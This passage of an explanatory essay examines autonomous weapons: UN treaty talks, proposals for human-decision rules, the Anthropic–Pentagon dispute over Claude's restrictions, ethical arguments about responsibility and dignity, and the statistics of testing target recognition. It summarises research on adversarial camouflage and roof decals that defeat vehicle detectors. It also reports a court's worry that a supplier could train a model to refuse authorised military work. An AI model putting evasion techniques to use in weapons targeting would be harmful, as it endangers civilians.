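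Late changes weakened the report. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changing widely supported provisions, and the final version no longer mentions design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Weeks earlier, the ICRC had called the requirements for testing, predictability and reliability essential. Without such requirements, governments can accept limits on where a weapon operates while saying little about the evidence that it will respect those limits.

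Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting a week later, where Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Austria's delegate warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. Countries use different weapons in different places, which favours national rules, but a country that writes its own limits can loosen them when they become inconvenient.

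The treaty's members held a five-day conference that ended on 21 November 2026. Most wanted binding rules, but the treaty works by consensus. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference president said the work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law can prohibit and which it can only regulate, so the two tiers remain.

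The expert group has two years to develop the instrument and will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying the path to a binding instrument is "still open". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. The month before, 163 states had called for such a mandate in a UN General Assembly committee. Any international rules from this process are therefore unlikely before late 2028, and governments may be free to ignore them.

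Even a binding text would need to define human control. According to Outlook India, China's defence ministry said in March that relevant weapons must remain under human control. Human control could mean that a person approves each attack, or merely that a person marks the square on a map where a weapon may hunt for vehicles.

### Five seconds, and a certificate before purchase

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a different kind of limit in April 2026. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, with notification to Congress, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. The group wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default, so that anyone who removes the human decision has to justify doing so.

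It argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that more time helps appreciably up to about seven seconds. Its sources include a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. Identifying an armoured vehicle through a drone's camera is a different task from understanding a road scene, and may well take longer. The group itself describes five seconds as a bare minimum that also requires training and a good interface.

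A weapon that displayed its target, waited five seconds and then fired unless somebody objected might satisfy a rule about time alone. That would provide supervision rather than approval, so Congress would have to require approval explicitly in the law.

The base gun would be exempt, and should be, because its operator could not approve fire on twenty drones in time. The vehicle hunter would need a waiver, because a pause is useless when jamming has cut off the person who would use it. The commander granting the waiver might be the one who wanted the attack, so the rule's value would depend largely on whether Congress followed up on the notifications.

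The group also proposes certifying systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. Developers would have to demonstrate privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. They would also supply a "model card", a standard document that describes the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers have validated the system, its known failures, and the uses it is unsuitable for. A card for the vehicle hunter might rule out using it in snow or within 10 kilometres of a town.

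This would make some operating limits terms of the purchase, before a brigade under pressure had a reason to stretch them. It would also give buyers a reason to reject a vague claim of "98 per cent accuracy". The card would need renewing after any update that changed what the munition recognised.

### Moving civilians, similar vehicles and enemies who adapt

Limits on time and place work much better together, because civilians can enter the permitted area after launch. The vehicle hunter's square begins 2 kilometres from a town, and a car at 60 kilometres an hour covers that distance in two minutes, so civilians could easily arrive during even a ten-minute mission. If the nearest town were 15 kilometres away, a car leaving it at launch would need fifteen minutes to reach the square, and a ten-minute mission would already be over. Even together, the two limits don't protect a farmer who was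 in the square all along.

The same weakness affects Brose's suggestion of areas that the military has warned everyone to leave. Some people will be too old or ill to go, and others will never hear the warning. Civilians who stay keep their legal protection, so a weapon could not lawfully treat everything that moved there as a target. A warning can still reduce the number of civilians at risk, as long as the weapon still distinguishes civilians from targets.

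In any area that isn't empty, the munition could mistake civilian or medical vehicles for military ones. Soldiers often drive ordinary pickups, and some armoured ambulances have the same hull as a troop carrier. Restricting the munition to tanks would exclude the pickups and make confusion with an ambulance less likely. The restriction could be a serious military disadvantage, because supply trucks, many of which look civilian, are often worth attacking, and a person would have to choose those targets.

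Enemies will also exploit any limits they know about. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that opponents can manipulate an autonomous system once they can predict its behaviour. An enemy who knew the munition attacked only tanks could carry ammunition in vans, and one who knew it avoided towns could park tanks there, which would put the residents in more danger from other weapons. Defenders of limits can reply that enemies already exploit the rules human soldiers follow, and that a treaty would reveal the permitted kinds of target but not the square or hour chosen for a particular attack. The objection is harder to answer for warned areas, because a warning that reaches civilians will also reach the enemy.

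Verification may be the hardest problem for a treaty. The limit on a munition's search area may be just a software setting, which foreign inspectors cannot see and the owner can change overnight. Inspectors are also unlikely to get much access. In the September talks, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript.

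Outsiders can check some limits without access to a weapon's software. A munition with fuel for fifteen minutes cannot search for an hour, whatever its software allows. Investigators can examine wreckage, as Ukrainian specialists did with the minicomputer linked to the Zaporizhzhia strike, and can compare the places a weapon hit with the limits its owner announced. These methods would expose repeated or flagrant violations more readily than a single changed setting. An army can check its own weapons much more easily, because its testers can inspect the software, lock the settings and record who changes them.

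## The case for keeping a human decision, for now or for good

Some people want a human to decide on every attack that could kill someone, however tightly the commander has limited the weapon. Their reason may be that today's machines are not good enough, or that no machine should ever have this authority. Speeches and petitions often mix these two reasons, but the reasons lead to different policies.

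Suppose the vehicle hunter passes every trial anyone can devise. It never attacks the bus or the ambulance, and it holds its fire when a tank crew climbs out with their hands up. Someone who had said "not yet" would then have to let it fire or explain what the trials missed, but someone who says "never" could accept the results and still refuse.

A permanent ban needs reasons that would hold even if a weapon scored perfectly in tests. Campaigners for such a ban often point to current failures because examples are easy to find, but engineers fix failures. CNAS, a Washington think tank, warned in *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) that the pace of change was a major problem for any ban based on the technology of the day. Those who want to require a human decision only for now need to state what evidence would end that requirement.

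### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic took the "not yet" position on autonomous weapons in its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. The company makes Claude, a general-purpose AI model that US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

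In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that without proper oversight such weapons could not match the judgement of trained troops, and that the guardrails they need don't exist today. He had also offered to help the Pentagon make these systems more reliable, which suggests he didn't think such weapons should be ruled out for good. Besides reliability, the company argued that giving up limits it considered essential would contradict its "deeply held values".

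The reliability claim is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, so it has little bearing on the base gun, which could work with a radar and fairly simple rules. It matters more for command software, where a general-purpose model might read reports, decide which vehicles are worth attacking and assign drones to them.

Amodei had sent the Pentagon a detailed explanation of his proposed guardrails in January. His public statement, however, includes no error rate or trial that would change the company's position, so outsiders can't tell whether a better model would be good enough.

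### The Pentagon's answer

In its public replies, the Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding whether Claude was ready to choose targets, but it did not argue that Claude was ready. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’*, the chief spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in using AI for either purpose but would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes a Pentagon statement that the military would not allow a vendor to "insert itself into the chain of command".

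Parnell's assurance is compatible with the demand for all lawful uses, because a buyer may want the freedom to decide later without asking a supplier, even about something it has no plans to do. The assurance was also fairly narrow. *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Parnell ruled out an interest in autonomous weapons "without human involvement". Drawing a square on a map counts as involvement, so the assurance does not cover weapons for which a commander does that.

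Both sides have a reasonable point. Anthropic knows how its model fails, and other manufacturers routinely tell customers what their products are unfit for. A use can also be lawful before anyone has shown that a particular model can do it well. On the other hand, the government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it fights, and an army cannot easily plan around a component whose supplier may forbid an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations".

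Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed mainly about who decides that a machine is ready. Independent trials could have settled part of their argument about reliability, but not whether Anthropic could still refuse after good results or whether the Pentagon could go ahead after bad ones.

### Two courts

At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose military systems to spying or sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

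The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process beforehand and misused one of the statutes. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

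On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block work the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that they did not matter under this law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company which enforces its restrictions openly and honestly is not this kind of risk under the law (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

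Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the military deploys it in a national security system. The appeals judges stressed that the company trains restrictions into the model. Both can be true, since a company with no access to a deployed model could still train a refusal into the next version. A commander would need to know about any such refusal before relying on the model in combat.

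Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). By early December there was no public sign of a decision. Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Neither ruling settles whether Claude or any other model could safely choose targets.

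### A platoon leader's mistake

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends human judgement by describing a day when his own judgement failed. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of them nearly blinded by a ricochet.

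Human approval did not prevent this wrongful engagement. Ramos had elite troops, air support and radio links, and he approved the attack because all his information agreed. A machine with the same reports might well have made the same mistake. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, so he wants machines to inform such decisions but not make them.

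He argues for human judgement in scenes where an image alone does not show what is happening. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers use context, behaviour and social cues to work out which, whereas software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. A person could also take responsibility for the mistake in Khost, and Ramos did so immediately, telling his commander that the decision had been his own.

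One firefight cannot show how often soldiers judge such scenes correctly. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons rely on an idealised human soldier who perceives accurately and reasons well. Ramos's platoon did not meet that ideal, even with every advantage. Bo (2025), in a reply to Heller, disputes the assumption that machines will target far more accurately than people. The section on approval and supervision covers the evidence on human error.

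Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them. The base gun's airspace is only partly like that, because a helicopter and friendly drones also use it. For close combat on the ground he says "never", because AI "structurally cannot replace what a human can do". But trials could prove this prediction about machines wrong. If software could tell a playing child from a bomber more reliably than Rangers can, Ramos would have to say what it still lacked. Philosophers, lawyers and campaigners have made other arguments for "never" that depend less on test results.

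### Does the law require a person to judge each attack?

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that the law of war already implicitly requires human judgement. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. He reasons that applying these rules takes human judgement, and that an automated process does not give a human life the consideration it is due. He concludes that nobody may let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined, "in each and every case", that the force is legitimate.

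Proportionality shows why the first premise is plausible. Suppose the vehicle hunter finds a tank parked beside the bus. If the tank is shelling a town, destroying it may justify some risk to the passengers. If the tank has broken down and its crew has left, destroying it probably doesn't justify that risk. The munition's camera might not show the difference, because the value of destroying the tank depends on the rest of the battle. There is also no agreed way to weigh the passengers' lives against the destruction of a tank.

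Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that the commander makes the legal judgement when activating the weapon. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, places the main duty of precaution on those who plan or decide on an attack. An artillery officer can meet that duty without seeing who is in a trench when the shells land. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College Press, also urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement for the whole engagement rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activation.

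The reply works for the base gun, because the value of stopping an attack drone barely changes during a one-minute alert and the commander can block fire towards the houses in advance. It works less well for the vehicle hunter, but the commander could reduce the problem by forbidding an attack when any other vehicle is within 100 metres. The munition would then pass up some lawful targets, but it would not have to judge whether destroying a tank justifies the risk to a nearby bus.

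The same protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but it lands within a minute or two. The vehicle hunter may fly for an hour after its link fails, which leaves much more time for the commander's judgement to go out of date.

The reply is even weaker when the targets are people because, as the Red Cross points out, a soldier who was fighting when the commander activated the weapon may be unconscious or surrendering when it arrives. A future machine might recognise wounds and surrender very reliably, and this part of the objection would then no longer apply. Asaro would still object, because he thinks the duty to decide belongs to a person whatever the machine can recognise.

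### Who answers for a death nobody chose?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a person had done this, it would plainly be a war crime, but Sparrow thinks nobody could fairly stand trial for it. His argument runs:

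1. A war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and above all for civilian deaths.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned buyers of the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chose the target, because the commander's orders did not determine that choice.
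4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical. He compares it to a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control but not mature enough to bear the blame. He thinks human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but expects armies to abandon it as battles speed up and enemies attack the radio links. He also notes that a version of the problem remains when a pilot approves an attack because a computer has identified the target.

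Most replies reject the third premise and place responsibility on whoever decides to deploy the weapon. Suppose a brigade launches 500 vehicle-hunting munitions, and trials have shown that about one launch in 100 ends in a wrongful attack. The commander does not choose which vehicles will be hit by mistake, but has knowingly accepted about five wrongful attacks and can be held responsible for that. If nobody has measured the error rate, the commander can be held responsible for launching without knowing it. Ramos took responsibility in a similar way for shots that other men fired on his authority.

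Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the solution is to divide responsibility along the chain of command. For the vehicle hunter, the officials who approved the munition, the officers who set its limits and the commander who launched it could each answer for their own decisions. Each share may become too small for anyone to be punished, however. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance, even for acts that person did not cause. This at least identifies someone to hold responsible, and it is fairer than surprising a junior officer with the blame, but it would restrain nobody if the army never punished the senior person.

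Sparrow anticipated the comparison with artillery, whose crews remain responsible when a shell lands off target. He accepted the comparison for the weapons of his time, and said it may be close enough for weapons that are autonomous only in the sense that their actions are not always predictable. The base gun and the vehicle hunter both fit that description. Neither has reasons of its own for killing prisoners, so the comparison works for them as long as testers can estimate how often they go wrong. Sparrow's argument is stronger against a system that forms and revises plans during a mission, because a commander may have no idea what kinds of mistake to expect.

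For this argument, predictability matters more than whether the target is a person or an object, but the two are connected. A weapon that attacks people has to deal with surrender, injury, disguise and ordinary civilian behaviour, so its commander will find it harder to predict than a gun that fires only at drones. Even a well-tested weapon will occasionally kill someone in a way nobody could reasonably have expected, and there may then be no crime, as with accidents involving ordinary weapons. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but rejects using a weapon if typically nobody can be held responsible for its victims.

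### Being killed by a classification

Many people would object to letting a machine choose a human being to kill even if it made no mistakes and a named general answered for everything it did. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, lists Asaro, Heyns and Docherty, who wrote *Shaking the Foundations* for Human Rights Watch in 2014, among those who have argued that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. In another paper that year, Human Rights Watch (2014) called for a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, although it thought none yet existed. Banning a weapon before anyone can test it makes most sense if the objection does not depend on how the weapon performs in tests.

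The argument starts from the premise that every person, including an enemy soldier, has a worth that a killer must take into account. Asaro takes this to mean that a human must make a considered and informed decision before taking a life. The argument also holds that only someone who understands what a death is, and could decide against it, can make that decision. Software that matches sensor data to a profile has no such understanding. A person killed because of such a match therefore dies without anyone having considered whether that person should, even if the match was correct and the attack lawful. Heyns (2017) points out that people remain in the wider decision-making loop, but that the computer determines whom to use force against.

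Accepted weapons already kill people whom no one has individually considered, which is an obvious difficulty for the argument from dignity. A gunner shelling a trench does not consider each soldier in it, and the person who launches a missile at a ship may never see its crew. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, it rules out most of modern warfare. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, later based a case against autonomous weapons on respect for the enemy. A response in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the supposed difference between these weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

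This reply defeats the dignity argument against the base gun, which classifies only uncrewed aircraft. It also considerably weakens the argument against the vehicle hunter. That munition may kill a tank crew, but it selects the tank, and armies have long used anti-tank mines that do the same without anyone watching. Someone who objects to the munition on grounds of dignity should probably object to those mines too.

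For weapons that select people, the comparison helps their supporters less. The closest existing weapon is the anti-personnel mine, which most countries have banned. Sparrow argued in 2007 that such mines are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. But governments banned them largely because they keep killing and maiming civilians long after a war, which a drone that shuts down after an hour would not do. The ban therefore gives the dignity argument some support but does not prove it. There is also a difference from shelling, since a gunner has chosen to attack the people in a particular trench, while the commander of a person-hunting drone has approved a description and left the machine to find people who fit it.

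That difference is more troubling at scale. A person has to choose the target of a single homing missile, but one decision could send thousands of drones across a whole district to attack anyone who fits the profile "armed man". *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that there are moral limits on how far anyone should systematise violence, and cites colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide as among the most destructive episodes of systematic killing.

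People who would always require a human decision on grounds of dignity also have to consider the extra deaths that rule might allow. Suppose that soldiers attacking fighters in a village would kill eight bystanders, and that a machine doing the same job would kill three. The bystanders have dignity too, and the rule would leave five more of them dead. Supporters of the rule can reply that no machine has shown such an advantage in a real village. That is a fair point today, but it supports the rule only until a machine does show one. Someone who relies only on dignity would have to keep the rule even then.

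## What testing can and cannot prove

Checking the claim that a machine would kill fewer bystanders than soldiers do requires measuring error rates. Testers can measure some error rates well and others hardly at all, depending mainly on how rare the error is and how closely the test resembles the place where an army will use the weapon.

### From simulation to monitoring in the field

Engineers usually begin by running the weapon's software in a simulated world, often much faster than real time, and varying the weather, terrain and targets. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes this as a way to examine trillions of scenarios. A simulation of the vehicle hunter might show that the weapon keeps searching after drifting out of its square, or that it cannot choose between two tanks at the same distance. Engineers can also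 simulate situations that would be too dangerous to stage. But simulation cannot show how the weapon would behave in conditions that the programmers left out.

Laboratory tests use real components and real pictures. Testers give the recognition model pictures that were not in its training data and count its mistakes. They also run the software on the small computer that the munition will carry, to check that it works fast enough. Engineers often compress a model to fit such a computer, and compression can change the model's outputs. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, requires a set of test data that developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. Otherwise a company could gradually tune its model to the test, even unintentionally.

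In live trials, testers put the complete weapon on a closed range and decide what it will meet there. The engine vibrates, the lens gets dusty and the jamming is real, so these trials can reveal faults that appear only when all the parts work together. But they are slow, because a team that manages ten flights a day needs 300 days for 3,000 flights.

In operational testing, ordinary military users take over and an opposing team tries to beat them. These tests can reveal that a tired brigade staff draws the square in the wrong place, or that the opposing team has learned to park its tanks among tractors. They are the most realistic tests before combat, but they cost so much that testers can examine only a few situations.

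Monitoring continues after troops receive the weapon. The Department of Defense guidebook says that complete testing beforehand is often impossible, and that many of the worst failures happen very rarely. Units record what the weapon does, and testers look for drift, a gradual change in conditions or in the model that makes the model less accurate. Monitoring would reveal little about the vehicle hunter, which sends back no picture of what it hits.

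Simulations cover more situations than live tests but are less accurate, so testers alternate between the two. In simulation, the vehicle hunter might make most of its mistakes at dusk, when trees hide half the target. The team can then use its few live flights to test similar scenes. If the live results differ from the simulated ones, the simulation is usually wrong, and engineers have to correct it and rerun the earlier tests.

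### How many trials it takes

Suppose the munition's true failure rate is p, where a failure means attacking a civilian vehicle that it should have left alone. The chance that it gets through one trial without a failure is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want this chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so that a weapon this bad would rarely pass. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

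n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a munition makes no mistakes in 2,995 trials, testers can state with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below one in 1,000.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below a small value p, testers need about 3/p trials without a failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, calculates how high the failure rate could still be after a given number of trials without a failure. It could be as high as 13.9 per cent after 20 trials and 5.8 per cent after 50. A sales demonstration in which a drone picks the right vehicle 20 times in a row is therefore weak evidence of reliability.

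A single failure makes testing much longer. Testers then need about 4,740 trials to bring the chance of seeing at most one failure down to 5 per cent or less.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

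In the earlier example of the large square, where the munition examined forty civilian vehicles, its error rate could be at most about one in 4,000. Showing that it meets this limit takes nearly 12,000 trials without a mistake, compared with 299 for the small, remote square with one civilian vehicle.

Testers with a looser standard need far fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI control software, calculates that showing with 90 per cent confidence that failures happen less than 5 per cent of the time takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. For a much stricter standard, *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that a self-driving car would need about 844 million failure-free miles to show a failure rate of about seven per billion miles, with a safety factor of two.

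The 95 per cent describes the test procedure. A munition with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so if twenty companies submitted munitions that bad, one would probably get through. Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they plan 2,995, see one failure and continue to 4,740, the bad munition gets a second chance, which raises its overall chance of passing to nearly 8 per cent.

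Engineers usually repair the fault after a failure. The repaired munition is a slightly different weapon, so someone has to argue that the earlier trials still apply to it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calculates how many more correct results a cautious assessor would need to regain confidence after one failure, and under one of its four theorems no finite number is enough.

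### When simulated trials count

No army will fly 30,000 live trials of a munition, but a large computer might simulate 3 million flights in a weekend. If none of them ended in a wrongful attack, the formula would rule out a failure rate of one in a million or higher, but only in the simulated world. Suppose one real encounter in 200 involves something the programmers left out, such as mud over an ambulance's red cross, and the munition wrongly attacks in half of those encounters. Its real failure rate is then at least one in 400, and more flights in the same simulation would not reveal it.

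Simulators leave out details that matter. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that models trained to recognise targets in simulated radar images do badly on real ones, at least partly because the simulators simplify the scene. If simulated images are too unrealistic for training, tests that use them are also doubtful.

A small number of live trials can check a simulation only roughly. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed printed decals for vehicle roofs to stop aerial recognition software from finding the vehicles. The simulated success rate was 12.1 per cent. They detected no effect with real printed decals, but the test was so small that the true rate could have been as high as 13.3 per cent, so it neither confirmed nor contradicted the simulation.

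Simulation is most convincing for the parts of a weapon that follow fixed rules. Testers can feed the base gun's software a huge range of positions and speeds and check that it never orders fire beyond 1.5 kilometres. Sometimes engineers can prove such a property mathematically and so need fewer trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a target of one failure in a billion, which takes about 3 billion trials by the formula. By the paper's method, if a proof covered 99 per cent of the situations the program will meet, 30 million trials on the remaining 1 per cent would be enough. Engineers can't prove that the vehicle hunter will recognise every ambulance, because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels are ambulances.

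### Why the mix of objects matters

Even with a well-measured error rate, a commander cannot predict what share of attacks will be wrongful without knowing what proportion of the objects in the square are lawful targets. Suppose, for illustration, that the vehicle hunter attacks 99 per cent of the lawful targets it examines and 1 per cent of other objects. Over many flights, a fleet of these munitions examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets and 9,900 are not. The fleet attacks 99 lawful targets and 99 other objects, so half of its attacks are wrongful.

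The result changes dramatically with the mix of objects, even though the munition is equally good at recognising them every time:

| Lawful targets among 10,000 objects | Lawful attacks | Wrongful attacks | Share of attacks that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (1 in 2) | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 (1 in 10) | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 100 (1 in 100) | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 (1 in 1,000) | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

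The first row might represent a valley where an armoured brigade is attacking and most civilians have left. The last row might represent farmland near a town after the tanks have moved on. The vehicle hunter could encounter roughly those conditions if its information is twenty minutes old.

A test range can easily resemble the first row. If the organisers set out ten tanks and ten other vehicles, 99 per cent of the munition's attacks will be correct, and a brochure may quote that figure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often do not match the mix of situations a system will meet in use. A test report is more useful if it gives separately the share of lawful targets the munition attacks and the share of other objects it attacks. The brigade's staff can then apply both rates to their best estimate of what is in the square.

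Making the munition better at finding tanks would barely reduce the share of its attacks that are wrongful. Even if it attacked every lawful target instead of 99 in 100, about half of the attacks in the third row would still be wrongful. To bring that share down to 1 per cent, the munition would have to attack no more than about one in 10,000 other objects, and testers would need nearly 30,000 trials without a mistake to show that it met this standard.

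The base gun would fire on fewer wrong targets during an alert than on a quiet night. If twenty attack drones and one friendly drone arrive during an alert, a gun with the same two error rates would fire on nearly all of the attackers, with a 1 per cent chance of firing on the friendly drone. On a quiet night with one attacker and 200 birds, it would fire on about two of the birds, and stray rounds could hit the houses beyond the fence. Letting the gun fire only during an alert may therefore prevent more mistakes than a modest improvement in its software.

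### Scenes unlike the tests

The formula also assumes that testers draw their scenes at random from the situations the weapon will meet. Thousands of successful trials may prove little if the real scenes are different. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, examined this with *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a large collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained a network on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil. The network correctly identified 96.8 per cent of vehicles in other images from those scenes, but 22.8 per cent in images from factory, urban and woodland scenes.

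Part of the reason is that the network had learned to recognise the ground. In a separate test, Shaya used training and test pictures from the same scenes and blanked out the vehicles. Given only the background, a network still identified 63.3 per cent of the vehicles correctly, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. In unfamiliar scenes the background was misleading, and accuracy rose from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent when the network was given only the vehicle.

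These numbers show that a model can score nearly 97 per cent in a test and then fail badly in a different landscape. A munition trained on pictures of tanks in fields and buses on roads might mistake a bus in a field for a tank. The numbers do not predict how often the vehicle hunter would be wrong, because it uses a camera and has to name one of 40 vehicle types, which is harder than telling a tank from a bus.

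Shaya also found that a model can be wrong without any sign of uncertainty. In one test, most vehicle types had training pictures from the same radar angle as the test, but a few had pictures only from a very different angle. The network identified those few types correctly only 9 per cent of the time, and labelled 89.5 per cent of their pictures as a type it had seen from the test angle in training. Shaya suggests comparing each picture's angle with the angles in the training data and referring the picture to a human analyst when the gap is large. A munition whose communications are jammed cannot refer a picture to an analyst, but its designers could program it to hold fire when the gap is large.

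Software that finds drones with heat-sensing cameras has similar trouble, which could affect the base gun. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compares detectors on several sets of images. For one set, an error measure called FDR was 0.030 after training on that same set and 0.760 after training on another. FDR usually stands for false discovery rate, the share of detections that are wrong. If it does here, about three-quarters of the detections were false alarms after training on the other set.

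*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of new military footage from France and Norway. The best approached 30 per cent average precision, a demanding score that reflects both finding objects and locating them accurately. The researchers counted tanks, cars and vans as one class, so the detectors did not have to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Purpose-built military software should do better, and the researchers conclude that training on pictures from the actual setting is still crucial.

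Engineers can partly recover the lost accuracy by retraining. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) adapted vehicle detectors to new places and improved a standard detection score by 4 to 23 per cent over training on the old place alone. Engineers must first collect images of the new place, which may be difficult behind enemy lines.

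### Deception and shared faults

Enemies do not choose scenes at random. If the munition misreads one scene in 3,000 and an enemy discovers which one, the enemy can recreate that scene every day, and the measured error rate no longer predicts much about how often the munition will err in combat.

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, used AI to repaint vehicles in photographs to blend into the scene while still looking natural to people. This lowered the detection score by more than 38 per cent. Most of the evidence comes from edited photographs, and paint on a real vehicle may work less well. The roof decals that Shrestha and colleagues designed had little effect on detectors even in simulation, at most 2.6 percentage points more than a control patch of the same size.

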